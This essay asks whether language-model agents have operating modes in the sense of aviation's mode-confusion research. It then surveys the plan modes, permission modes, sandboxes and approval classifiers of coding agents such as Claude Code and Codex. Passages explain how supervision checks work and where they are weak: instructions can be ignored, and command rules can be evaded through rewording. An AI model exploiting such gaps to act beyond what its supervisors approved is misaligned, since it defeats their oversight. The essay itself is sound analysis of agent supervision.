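# Do Language-Model Agents Have Operating Modes?

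## What is an operating mode, and why do supervisors lose track of it?

An operating mode is a configuration of a machine that determines how it behaves and how it interprets user input. For example, pressing the shutter button of a digital camera takes a picture in photo mode and starts a recording in video mode. Modes let a few controls do many jobs, but the user has to know which mode the machine is in. Mode confusion occurs when a supervisor believes the machine is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. Since the 1980s, researchers have used this idea to explain why trained pilots lose track of autopilots that are working as designed, sometimes with fatal results.

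The idea may or may not carry over to language-model agents. In these programs, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works through a task over many steps while a person supervises with varying attention. The supervisor can be badly surprised, as a pilot can. Their surprise counts as mode confusion only if the agent has modes, and to answer that question we first need the older account of modes.

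### From operator to supervisor

A driver who switches on cruise control stops working the pedals and watches a machine control the car's speed. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) diagrams it with a computer between the human operator and the process. In an inner loop, the computer continuously reads the state of the process and adjusts it. In an outer loop, the human gives the computer goals and reads what comes back. The human's work becomes planning, giving commands, monitoring, noticing when the computer fails or finishes, stepping in when necessary, and learning from the experience.

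Supervising an automated system is an awkward job. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, describes it with a coffee machine. Someone who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop and sleeps well. Someone who had to supervise the machine all night would be "on the loop", and would need to know what state it was in, which state came next, and what might stop it from getting there. Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-qualified pilot, notes that the makers of flight computers tried to give pilots this information with a display that names the current mode. Airlines also spend heavily on teaching the sequences of modes, but the modes still take pilots by surprise.

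The same basic problem occurs in much simpler devices. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that can operate a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. A viewer presses "VCR", then "play", and the film starts. When the phone rings, the viewer presses "mute" and nothing happens, because the mute function controls the television and the remote is still in VCR mode. No light or switch position on the remote shows the current mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last. This kind of slip is called a mode error. By the psychologist Donald Norman's standard definition, a person makes a mode error when they carry out an intention in the way that suits one mode while the device is in another.

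### The cruise control that came back

Andre and Degani's main example is an incident that happened to Degani. He was driving on a highway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. Bored and tired, he turned on the cruise control and pressed the set-speed button. Several minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60. By the time he reached his exit, some ten miles later, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was on and engaged.

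The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve into a busy intersection. He lifted his foot, meaning to glide down and take the turn slowly. The car slowed as he expected, but when its speed dropped just below 40, the cruise control resumed and the car jolted forward. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

Andre and Degani break the system into five levels, each a combination of what the machine is doing and what the driver is doing.

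| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed by hand |
| 2 | On | Controls speed by hand |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls speed by hand |
| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides with the gas pedal |
| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle |

Turning the system on took Degani from level one to level two. Pressing the set-speed button took him to level five, where the machine held 40. Pressing the gas pedal took him to level four. (Touching the brake would have taken him to level three, with 40 still in memory for the "resume" button to restore.) Then, on the ramp, the system went from level four to level five by itself, which is the only automatic transition in the scheme.

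Levels two and four look the same from the driver's seat. In both, the driver's foot is on the pedal, the car is doing 60 and the cruise-control switch is on. They differ only after the driver lifts that foot, when the car keeps slowing if it was in level two but slows to 40 and holds that speed if it was in level four.

Andre and Degani argue that a person needs three things to predict a machine: a correct model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and some record of its current state. A driver who had memorised the table above would have a perfect model but still couldn't predict what the car would do, because the table lists different outcomes for two situations that look the same. Andre and Degani therefore call the combined system of driver and car non-deterministic, even though the car always follows its rules.

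This argument holds only if the driver doesn't remember the last transition, since a driver who remembered pressing the button would have known what to expect. Andre and Degani impose this condition deliberately, because they think a display should make remembering unnecessary. That seems fair, given that the driver, tired and in the dark, had only his memory of a transition ten miles earlier to rely on.

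### Two crashes

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 on a night approach to Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. One knob set both values, and pressing it switched between them. Both values also appeared in the same small window. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the window showed "-3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the ground about 45 seconds later.

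This is the standard example of mode confusion, but it calls for a little more caution than it usually gets. The French commission of investigation could not establish for certain why the descent was so steep. According to the FAA's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), the commission considered it "quite probable" that the crew misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control panel malfunctioned. In any of these cases, the crew also failed to notice that the aircraft was descending at four times the proper rate. The commission attributed this to a late change of approach, a sudden rush of work, two pilots who hardly spoke to each other and were both watching the horizontal track, and the lack of a ground-proximity alarm. Unlike Degani's car, the aircraft did show its mode, in letters next to the number. Later versions of the display add two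 zeros, so the dangerous setting reads "-3300".

The other A320 crash came two years earlier. On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines flight came down on a golf course about 2,800 feet short of the runway at Bangalore, in clear weather, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard. The pilots were steering by hand while an automatic system managed the engines. About 35 seconds before impact, that system switched to a mode called idle open descent. In this mode, the engines stay at idle and the aircraft holds its speed by raising or lowering its nose, which is sensible when descending from high altitude but dangerous 500 feet above the ground.

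Bhat (1990), the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the reason for the mode change could not be identified. The Indian government accepted the report but settled on a most probable reason. The flying pilot had asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute, and his colleague seems to have turned the neighbouring knob and selected an *altitude* of 700 feet. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain why that would have been enough to put the aircraft into open descent. One of the three ways to enter that mode was to select a lower altitude while the system was levelling off at an earlier target, so a pilot could enter it without selecting the mode itself.

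The case is less clean in the last half-minute, because the crew learned which mode they were in. About 24 seconds before impact, the pilot in the right-hand seat said aloud that they were in idle open descent, according to the second-by-second reconstruction in the FAA's *Airbus A320-231* (Sarter and Woods put the discovery at ten seconds). The crew then turned to the flight directors, which draw guidance bars on each pilot's screen. Switching off both would have made the engines hold speed again. Switching off only one clears the bars from that pilot's screen but leaves the engines at idle, and the evidence indicates that they switched off only one. Neither pilot mentioned the airspeed, which dropped from 132 knots to 106. Bhat blamed the pilots for not pushing the throttles forward "in spite of knowing that the plane was in idle/open descent mode".

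Mode confusion can therefore explain how the Bangalore crew got into trouble, but it explains much less of why they stayed in it, because they knew the name of the mode and still did not recover.

### When the machine changes mode by itself

Accident reports are a poor way to learn how common such lapses are, because they cover only flights that went wrong. Sarter and Woods looked for lapses in a simulator instead, having 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour scenario from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing their training on it.

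Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on, the system that moves the thrust levers automatically. Up to 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards takeoff thrust, and above that speed it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting it when they described the procedure. Three of the sixteen noticed the omission when asked about it directly, and two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. The other four pilots got it right at once, though one of them thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

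These pilots were answering a question, not stopping an aircraft, so the figures show what they could recall and only suggest what they would do. By Sarter and Woods's count, 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Another three could explain it but had failed to apply what they knew, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. Fourteen pilots also proposed at least one ineffective way to leave the approach mode. When the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the final descent, its indicator disappeared from the main display, and some pilots who were looking straight at that display took several minutes to notice.

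Experience helped in some ways. Five of the six newcomers forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But flying the aircraft every day mostly taught people the modes they used regularly, and one participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Results like these led Sarter and Woods to extend Norman's concept of mode error from errors of commission to errors of omission. The concept came out of work on devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user presses a key, so every error is a wrong input. A flight management system can change mode without pilot input, either when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe condition. A pilot can therefore commit a mode error by missing the change and doing nothing. Sarter and Woods also shifted the emphasis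 to mode awareness, the supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

An indirect transition is a change of mode that the machine makes without an explicit command from its supervisor. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, relays a typical one from a Boeing 737 captain's report. The aircraft was turning to an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from the traffic ahead. The jolt switched the autopilot out of the mode that steers to a heading and into one that follows the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft turned about 70 degrees too far before a controller intervened.

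A typical airliner has around 25 modes for thrust, heading and altitude, and the display marks each change with a green box that appears for a few seconds. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of the changes. In a separate simulator experiment, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, with the usual notification each time, and 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. The article reports both figures second-hand and gives no details of the methods, but they suggest, like the Los Angeles flights, that pilots can lose track of the mode even when it is displayed.

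Pilots usually discover the problem when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and rarely by reading the display. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) calls this an automation surprise: the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew does not expect. The paper lists questions that pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" It says surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the supervisor does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do.

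None of those three conditions refers to a mode. An automation surprise is any machine behaviour that contradicts what its supervisor expected, and mode confusion is only one possible cause. A failed sensor can also cause one, and so can a supervisor who knows which mode the machine is in but misunderstands what that mode does. Aviation writers often call this misunderstanding mode confusion too. The definition that Rosenkrans quotes covers both a crew with the wrong mode in mind and a crew with a poor mental model of the right one. The narrow sense, having the wrong mode in mind, is more useful for deciding whether a machine has modes, because people can have a poor mental model of a machine that has none.

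### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, which produces a large, fixed set of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model uses these weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software around it then samples a token (picks one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of sampling, the same text can lead to different continuations. Developers can turn the randomness down so that the software always picks the most likely token, but a small change in the text may still lead to a different continuation.

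A model's context is all the text it receives at one moment. In a chatbot, the context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. In an agent, it also holds descriptions of tools for actions such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command, along with the results of using them. Software called the harness supplies the instructions and tool descriptions. When the model produces text in the format of a tool request, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again.

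Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a website's login page has stopped working. The harness assembles a context from its standing instructions, the list of tools and the programmer's request. The model produces a request to read the login code, and the harness fetches the file and appends it to the context. The model then produces a command to run the tests, and the harness runs them and appends the error messages. After forty rounds, the context may be hundreds of pages long, and nearly all of it is text the programmer didn't write and probably won't read. The model's weights haven't changed. Everything specific to this job is in the context or in files that a tool can read back into it.

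Sheridan's diagram fits this arrangement fairly well. The model and the harness take the place of his computer, between a person and a process, and the person plans, gives instructions, watches, and steps in. The fit is less obvious for modes. Engineers gave the A320 a stored value for the active vertical mode, which both the control software and the display read. A harness can hold a similar value, such as one that lets an agent read files but not change them. The model itself has only its weights, which do not change during the job, and its context, which changes at every step.

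### What the classical account assumes

Researchers who studied cockpits and cruise controls seldom had to ask whether their machines had modes, because they could look the modes up. Their account of mode confusion rests on four assumptions that are natural for such machines.

- There are few modes. Degani's cruise control has five levels and an airliner has about 25 modes, which pilots already find too many. Boeing engineers once proposed a design with seven.
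- Somebody designed them. Each mode has a name, a purpose and a rule for what the machine does in it. The Bangalore inquiry found no defect in the aircraft, and open descent did what its designers meant it to do.
- The transitions between them follow defined rules. Even the ones that ambush pilots are in the specification, like the change to open descent when someone selects a lower altitude during a level-off. An engineer can draw the complete diagram, as Andre and Degani did.
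- A display can show them. American certification rules take this for granted: under the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (2026), the regulation for airliner autopilots, manufacturers must indicate the current mode, any armed mode (one waiting for its conditions before it engages), and every transition and reversion. The position of a selector switch does not count.

The fourth assumption matters most in practice. Adding two zeros to an A320's display works as a remedy only because the aircraft is definitely in one mode or the other and an instrument can detect which. Neither is guaranteed for an agent whose behaviour depends on everything in its context, and its supervisor has no diagram to consult.

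## Does a mode have to be designed, or discrete?

A language-model agent comes with no diagram of its modes, so whether it has any depends on what counts as a mode. Researchers have used several definitions, which lead to mostly the same conclusions about aircraft but different ones about language models.

### Exclusive behaviours, or meanings of commands

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) complained in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* that, after more than ten years of research, "it remains surprisingly unclear what a mode confusion actually is". Some of the papers they surveyed did not define a mode. Others followed the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose group defined a mode in 1997 as a mutually exclusive set of system behaviours. On this definition, a machine in one mode behaves in ways it does not in another.

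In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) applied Leveson's definition to the part of an autopilot that calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll. The definition suits this machine well because each mode is either selected or cleared, some selected modes are either armed or active, and written rules govern every change. Even so, the people who knew the rules best did not know everything that followed from them. Joshi and colleagues listed 19 ways to enter roll mode, a default that the pilot never selects directly, and then used software to try to prove the list complete. The attempt failed but revealed two more. The search was practical because the mode logic consists almost entirely of on-off settings and short lists of values.

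In a 1990 book on interface design, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby defined a mode as a mathematical function from the user's commands to their meanings. Two modes differ if at least one command means something different in them. For instance, a camera's shutter button takes a picture in photo mode and starts or stops recording in video mode.

A later paper by Gow, Thimbleby and Cairns, *Automatic critiques of interface modes*, treats a mode as a set of states in which an interface behaves in a particular way. A phone can then be in several modes at once. For example, one mode can be the set of states where "cancel" returns to the main menu, and another the set where two particular buttons lock the keypad. Their software needs a complete diagram of the interface, which it searches for sets like these, whether or not a designer has named them. So a mode does not have to be designed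 as one.

Gow and colleagues also look for rules that almost hold. If "cancel" returns to the main menu from 98 of a phone's 100 screens, users will probably learn the rule and wrongly expect it to work on the other two. The designer chooses how many exceptions a rule can have and still count as almost holding.

### A mode as a set of possible futures

Bredereke and Lankenau developed a more exact definition and tested it on a robotic wheelchair called Rolland. The user steers with a joystick, while software detects obstacles and brakes or steers around them.

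Bredereke and Lankenau base their definition on what the user can observe, which is not the inside of the machine but events such as the joystick moving forward, the chair starting to roll, or a wall coming within 70 centimetres. They define a state as the machine's potential future behaviour, meaning what it may do and what it may refuse to do after a given history of events. Two histories leave the chair in the same state if its potential future behaviour is the same after both.

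This produces far too many states. An earlier paper, *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002), gives the example of a chair whose wheels are about to turn to 30 degrees or to 35. These are separate states, but the difference does not matter for avoiding obstacles. The paper therefore simplifies the description to what matters for safety. For instance, all speeds above 80 centimetres per second become the single event "fast". A mode is a state of this simplified description.

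They treat the user's expectations in the same way, as a second machine in the user's head that changes state whenever the user notices an event. Users miss some events, such as a wall behind the chair that only the sensors can detect. They therefore compare the machine as the user perceives it with the machine as the user imagines it.

For this comparison, Bredereke and Lankenau use a relation called refinement, which computer scientists normally use to check a program against its specification. Here the specification is what the user expects. The perceived machine refines those expectations if it never does anything the user has ruled out and always does what the user is counting on. For example, someone who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Silence would surprise them, and so would their own phone starting to ring.

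Refinement applies in only one direction. The user may allow for more outcomes than the machine can produce, because people who know they can't predict what comes next won't be surprised by it. Most earlier researchers, including Leveson's group, wanted the user's model and the machine's model to match exactly.

An automation surprise is then any failure of refinement between the full descriptions. A mode confusion is a failure that remains when both descriptions include only what matters for safety. This definition needs no extra condition to tie the surprise to modes, because a state here is just a set of possible futures. If the machine does something the user had ruled out, the machine and the user's model of it were already in different states.

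The wheelchair example shows how broad this definition is. Lankenau supplied the mental model, and a program that compared it with the chair's behaviour found an error. He believed the wheels always pointed straight ahead when the chair stood still, but he could turn them. The error matters for safety because a driver who starts steering only once the chair is moving may turn too wide to clear an obstacle. Lankenau was in mode confusion by his own definition but not in the narrower sense, since he knew the chair had halted and was wrong only about what it could do then. His definition also covers confusions caused by missed events, bad simplifications and memory lapses. This breadth makes it less useful for finding out whether a machine has modes, because any surprise that matters will imply at least two.

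### Too few states, then too many

For a language-model agent, the history is the context, and the events are tokens or the tool requests they form. Read literally, the wheelchair definition is useless here, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. Almost any text can therefore follow any other, but need not. All contexts leave the same possibilities open, except where the harness blocks an action outright, so an agent that nearly always asks before deleting a file would be in the same mode as one that almost never does. Leveson's definition has the same problem, because neither agent's behaviours exclude the other's.

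The obvious fix is to compare how likely each future is, not just whether it is possible. Two histories then count as the same state only if every future is equally likely after both.

Computer scientists and physicists already have tests of this kind. In computer science, the Myhill–Nerode equivalence applies to machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever continuation one adds to both, the machine either accepts both results or rejects both. For example, a machine that accepts only strings with an even number of a's divides infinitely many strings into two classes, odd and even, so the smallest such machine has exactly two states. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends the idea to language models by comparing the probabilities of the next symbol after every possible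 continuation.

The physicists' version comes from computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes that calls its classes causal states. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) gives the rule for forming them as "group pasts that lead to the same distribution of futures." A fair coin has a single causal state, because no sequence of past flips changes the odds of the next. *Computational Mechanics* describes how to build the groups in stages, starting with pasts that give the same odds for the next observation and then looking further ahead.

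The coin and the odd-even machine reduce a huge number of histories to one or two states, but a language model keeps almost all contexts distinct at the first stage. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give the same internal state at the last token, the state from which the model computes its next prediction. The proof treats the difference between two prompts' internal states as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random starting weights have zero probability of being in it. It can't be zero for all weights, because for any two different prompts one can construct weights that give them different states. The usual method of training does not move the weights into the small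 set either. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two prompts with the same state.

The equivalence test compares output probabilities, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches how to extend the proof to internal states. Both proofs assume weights of unlimited precision. Real computers round numbers, and coarse rounding can make two prompts indistinguishable, so "every context is its own state" is an idealisation. The proofs also don't establish the size of the differences between states, which may be far too small to matter.

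An instruction can change a model's output enough to be detected even in an unrelated task. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love cats and then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. They did the same with dogs, eagles and owls. From 10,000 continuations per animal, their method reconstructed an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

The number of states is also enormous. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one, and treats each possible context as a state. The number of states grows as T^K, where T is the vocabulary size and K is the maximum context length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum context of ten tokens give about 10⁴⁷ states, compared with an airliner's 25 modes. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026)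 suggests keeping only the "meaningful" contexts. This removes the gibberish, but the number of states still grows exponentially with context length, and each sensible context is still a separate state.

An agent also doesn't return to an earlier state during a job, as long as the harness only adds to the context. Pilots can get used to a mode by encountering it on many flights, but an agent's supervisor never sees exactly the same state twice.

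Thimbleby's definition of a mode as a function from commands to meanings also gives each context its own mode. For an agent, the meaning of a command such as "tidy up this folder" is a set of probabilities for everything the agent might do in response. Every change to the context shifts these probabilities and therefore changes the function.

### Choosing what matters, and how closely

Ordinary machines have a milder form of this problem. Bredereke and Lankenau cite a 1998 thesis by Gavin Doherty, who observed that virtually any two states of an interactive system can be distinguished by some sequence of inputs. Doherty concluded that any account of modes must start from what is relevant to the user.

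Suppose, then, that we only care whether an agent deletes a file without asking. We count every command that does this as one event, so each context has a single number, the probability of that event. This is still not enough, because the probabilities will nearly always differ between contexts, if only in the sixth decimal place. "Fast" worked for the wheelchair because the chair either exceeded 80 centimetres per second or did not. With probabilities, we must also choose a tolerance, the largest difference we are prepared to ignore.

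Here are invented probabilities of unrequested deletion for two agents, each in four contexts.

| Context | Gradual agent | Divided agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.93 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the gradual agent's context A matches B, B matches C, and C matches D, because each pair is 0.04 apart. But A doesn't match C or D, which are 0.08 and 0.12 away from it. Matching is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't sort the contexts into groups. One could put A with B and C with D, or put B with C and leave A and D on their own. Choosing the fewest groups favours the first division, but that puts B and C in different modes even though they are exactly as alike as A and B. With a fifth context at 0.18, three different divisions would tie for the fewest groups.

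For the divided agent, any tolerance from 0.02 to 0.87 groups A with B and C with D. The choice of tolerance is still arbitrary, but it hardly matters, which is a good reason to say that this agent has two modes with respect to deleting files. A behavioural regime is a range of contexts over which an agent behaves in much the same way. The divided agent has two clear regimes, and it would have them even if its developers had never intended or noticed them.

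The right tolerance also depends on the stakes. With a tolerance of 0.05, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.04 count as the same, although the second is forty times the first. A programmer with good backups might accept that, but one without backups should not.

Researchers faced the problem of tolerance when they tried to summarise neural networks as small, readable state machines. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) treat two probabilities as equal if they are within a tolerance of each other. They point out that this relation is not transitive, so their program has to choose among possible clusterings. Carrasco and colleagues object that the clusters are not unique, and they prefer fixed bins.

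With bins 0.05 wide starting at zero, the gradual agent's contexts fall into three groups: A, B, and C with D. That division is unique, but only because someone fixed the edges of the bins. Move the edges up by 0.02, and A shares a bin with B while C and D separate. Weiss and colleagues considered bins too, and thought they might be too harsh at the edges, where 0.049 and 0.051 would land in different groups. (Another option is to let a context belong to a mode to some degree.)

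The example also covers only the next action. Carrasco and colleagues count two histories as matching only if they still match after every continuation. Two contexts might give the same probability of deletion now and very different ones an hour later, if one of them contains an instruction to stop asking for permission once the tests pass. Likewise, two levels of Degani's cruise control looked identical until the driver lifted his foot. A program could check the wheelchair exhaustively because each check involved only about 100,000 states. Someone testing a language model can try only a sample of continuations, so any grouping of contexts may not hold outside that sample.

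A machine can be predictable without having a small set of modes. Carrasco and colleagues construct two models that produce strings of a single letter. In the steady model, the probability that the string continues is always 0.5. In the irregular model, it is 0.4 at some lengths and 0.6 at others, with no regular pattern. The two models agree at every length to within a tolerance of 0.15. In the steady model, all strings match one another. But the irregular model has infinitely many strings of which no two match, because adding the same continuation to any two of them can put one at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. A supervisor who expected the irregular model to continue about half the time would never be far wrong, even though they could not learn its states.

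### Specifications in place of requirements

Bredereke and Lankenau describe the machine through its requirements document, which states what the machine should do after any history of events. They also recommend a separate or clearly marked part for safety. Language models have no comparable document, so agents might seem to fall outside the definition.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because Bredereke and Lankenau allow for existing systems that have no such document. They say that engineers may have to "reverse engineer" one from the implementation. The definition therefore needs a description of how the machine behaves, but it doesn't matter who writes it or when. Testers can write part of such a description for an agent by running it many times in chosen contexts and recording how often it deletes files unasked. People still have to decide which events matter.

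Some AI companies publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe largely in ordinary English how they intend their models to behave. These documents are most useful for deciding which behaviours are relevant. If one requires a model to ask before destroying a user's data, testers know to count unrequested deletions. It can also define intended modes by setting one rule for contexts where the user has authorised deletions and another for contexts where the user has not.

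A behaviour specification is much less useful as a description of the model than as a statement of what its developers want. Training brings the model closer to the specification without guaranteeing a match, so a supervisor who took the document as a description would be surprised wherever the model departs from it.

Even a designed machine's manual can be wrong about when the machine changes mode. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues compared what a pilot's guide would lead pilots to expect with a specification of the automation itself, using an example loosely based on the MD-11 airliner. The guide and the specification gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent, and the automation had control modes that no display showed to the pilot. A statement of intentions for a trained machine deserves even more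 caution than such a manual.

Ambiguous wording is a further problem. Bredereke and Lankenau assume a general consensus on what the events are, which is reasonable for cockpits, where pilots and designers agree on what counts as pressing a button. "Deleted a file" is nearly as clear, although it may be uncertain whether overwriting a file with an empty one counts. "Without asking" is much less clear. A programmer who wrote "tidy up this folder" may or may not have given permission to delete its contents. Two careful testers with the same specification could record the same session differently, and so get different probabilities and perhaps different modes.

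Finally, a specification that leaves a lot open is easy to satisfy but gives a supervisor little help in predicting what the model will do. If it leaves the decision to delete a file to the model's judgement, the model may comply either by asking first or by deleting the file straight away, and a supervisor who has understood the specification will be ready for both. Under the refinement test, that supervisor cannot be confused about this decision, even though they cannot predict whether the file will be deleted.

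## Which modes do developers build into agents, and do they hold?

Developers deliberately build some modes into agents and give them names and buttons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it studies a program and proposes changes without making any. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have plan modes too. Several companies also release models with a setting for whether the model answers straight away or writes out long reasoning first.

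These modes differ in what keeps the agent in them. Suppose a developer wants a mode in which an agent doesn't write files. In an enforced mode, the harness blocks every request to write a file. In an instructed mode, the developer adds an instruction to the context not to write files (the same method can give a model a persona). In a trained mode, the developer trains the model on many examples until it stops writing files whenever a certain marker appears in its context. The supervisor may see the same label on the screen in all three cases.

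### What changes when someone selects a mode

Some code editors exchange messages with coding agents in a shared format called the Agent Client Protocol. The protocol's *Session Modes* page gives the example of an agent with three modes. In "ask" mode, the agent requests permission before making any change. In "architect" mode, it designs software without implementing it, and in "code" mode, it has full access to its tools. The agent sends the editor this list and the name of the current mode, so the editor has a stored value to display, like the one behind an A320's mode display.

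According to the same page, modes "often" affect the agent's standing instructions, its available tools, and whether it asks for permission before using them. The protocol does not require a mode to affect any of these. The editor receives only the mode's name and an optional description, so it can display "architect" but cannot determine whether the agent has lost its write tools or has only been instructed not to use them.

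Mastra's *Modes*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, shows how small the difference between modes can be in code. A Mastra mode can supply instructions, tools and a preferred model, and exactly one mode is active at a time. The opening example defines a "plan" mode and a "build" mode that differ only in their names, which one is the default, and a single sentence of instructions, which for the plan mode is "Reason about the task before making changes." Both modes leave every tool available. To restrict the tools in a mode, a developer has to add a list of permitted ones. The others are then hidden from the model, and it can't call them.

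Both users and agents can switch modes. Under the Agent Client Protocol, an agent can change its own mode and notify the editor. This typically happens at the end of planning, when the model calls a tool to signal that it is ready to start work. The harness usually prompts the user first, and the protocol's example offers three options: start and accept every action automatically, start and approve actions by hand, or keep planning. If the harness doesn't prompt the user, the change is an indirect transition, and the user has to notice it on the display. Gemini CLI has one tool for entering plan mode and another for leaving it (enter_plan_mode and exit_plan_mode), according to Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*.

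### Removing a tool, or telling the model not to use it

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (December 2025) inspected the software and found that plan mode added a passage to the context telling the model that it "MUST NOT make any edits" except to the file containing the plan. The harness then repeated reminders. Ronacher had expected the mode to make the agent's tools read-only, but the editing tools were still available, and the model apparently used one of them to write the plan. The model could also enter plan mode by itself, with the same effect as the user pressing the key for it.

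In limited testing, Ronacher noticed little difference between how the agent used tools in plan mode and how it normally used them. He did not measure how often it edited files despite instructions not to, so his inspection shows what kept the agent in plan mode at the time, but not how reliably it worked.

Plan mode has kept its name but changed from an instructed mode to a mostly enforced one. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that skips nearly all checks.

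Only the version that blocks edits creates a new state in Bredereke and Lankenau's sense, because an agent that is merely instructed not to make edits can still make them.

An agent whose editing tools are blocked can still overwrite a file if it can run shell commands. In plan mode, Claude Code handles these commands separately, in one of three ways. If bypass permissions is available in an interactive terminal session, commands run with almost no checks. Otherwise, if auto mode is available and the user hasn't changed the default setting, a second model approves or blocks most commands. If neither applies, the harness prompts the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set. The status bar shows "plan mode on" in all three cases, so a supervisor who knows the mode still needs to know two other settings to predict how a command will be handled.

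OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates Codex's sandbox mode, which limits what commands can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the user's machine, so the limit applies however the model words the command. Rules that match a command's wording are easier to get around. Anthropic warns that when an optional feature called Code Mode is on, Claude can run commands in forms that the user's rules don't match.

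Codex has three sandbox modes and three basic approval policies, which make nine combinations before counting network settings. A user has to know both settings to know what the agent can do. In the read-only sandbox, for example, the agent can still edit a file if approvals are on request and the user agrees, but it can only read if approvals are set to "never".

Codex also has a plan mode made of instructions. The prompt in *plan prompt (#9975)*, a change to Codex's open-source code, tells the model that it is in plan mode until a message from the developer ends it, whatever the user's tone or intent. If the user asks it to carry out a task, it should plan the task instead. This fits Thimbleby's definition of a mode, because "fix the login page" is a request for a plan inside the mode and a request for the fix itself outside it. The transition rule is explicit, but it is text in the context,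 and nothing in the prompt guarantees that the model will follow it. OpenAI recommends the read-only sandbox for users who want to plan without any changes to their files.

Instructions remain useful because they can express distinctions that a list of tools cannot. For example, a user can ask the model in one sentence to avoid edits that would confuse existing customers, and the model may well comply. A harness can't easily block only those edits, though it can easily block all edits to a folder.

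### Modes that change without a command

Claude Code has six permission modes, and recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default. In this mode, the agent does not routinely ask for permission. Instead, a second model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run and blocks some of them, including those that go beyond what the user asked for. A blocked action does not run, but which actions are blocked depends partly on the classifier's judgement. Anthropic publishes a long list of things the classifier blocks by default, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, but warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

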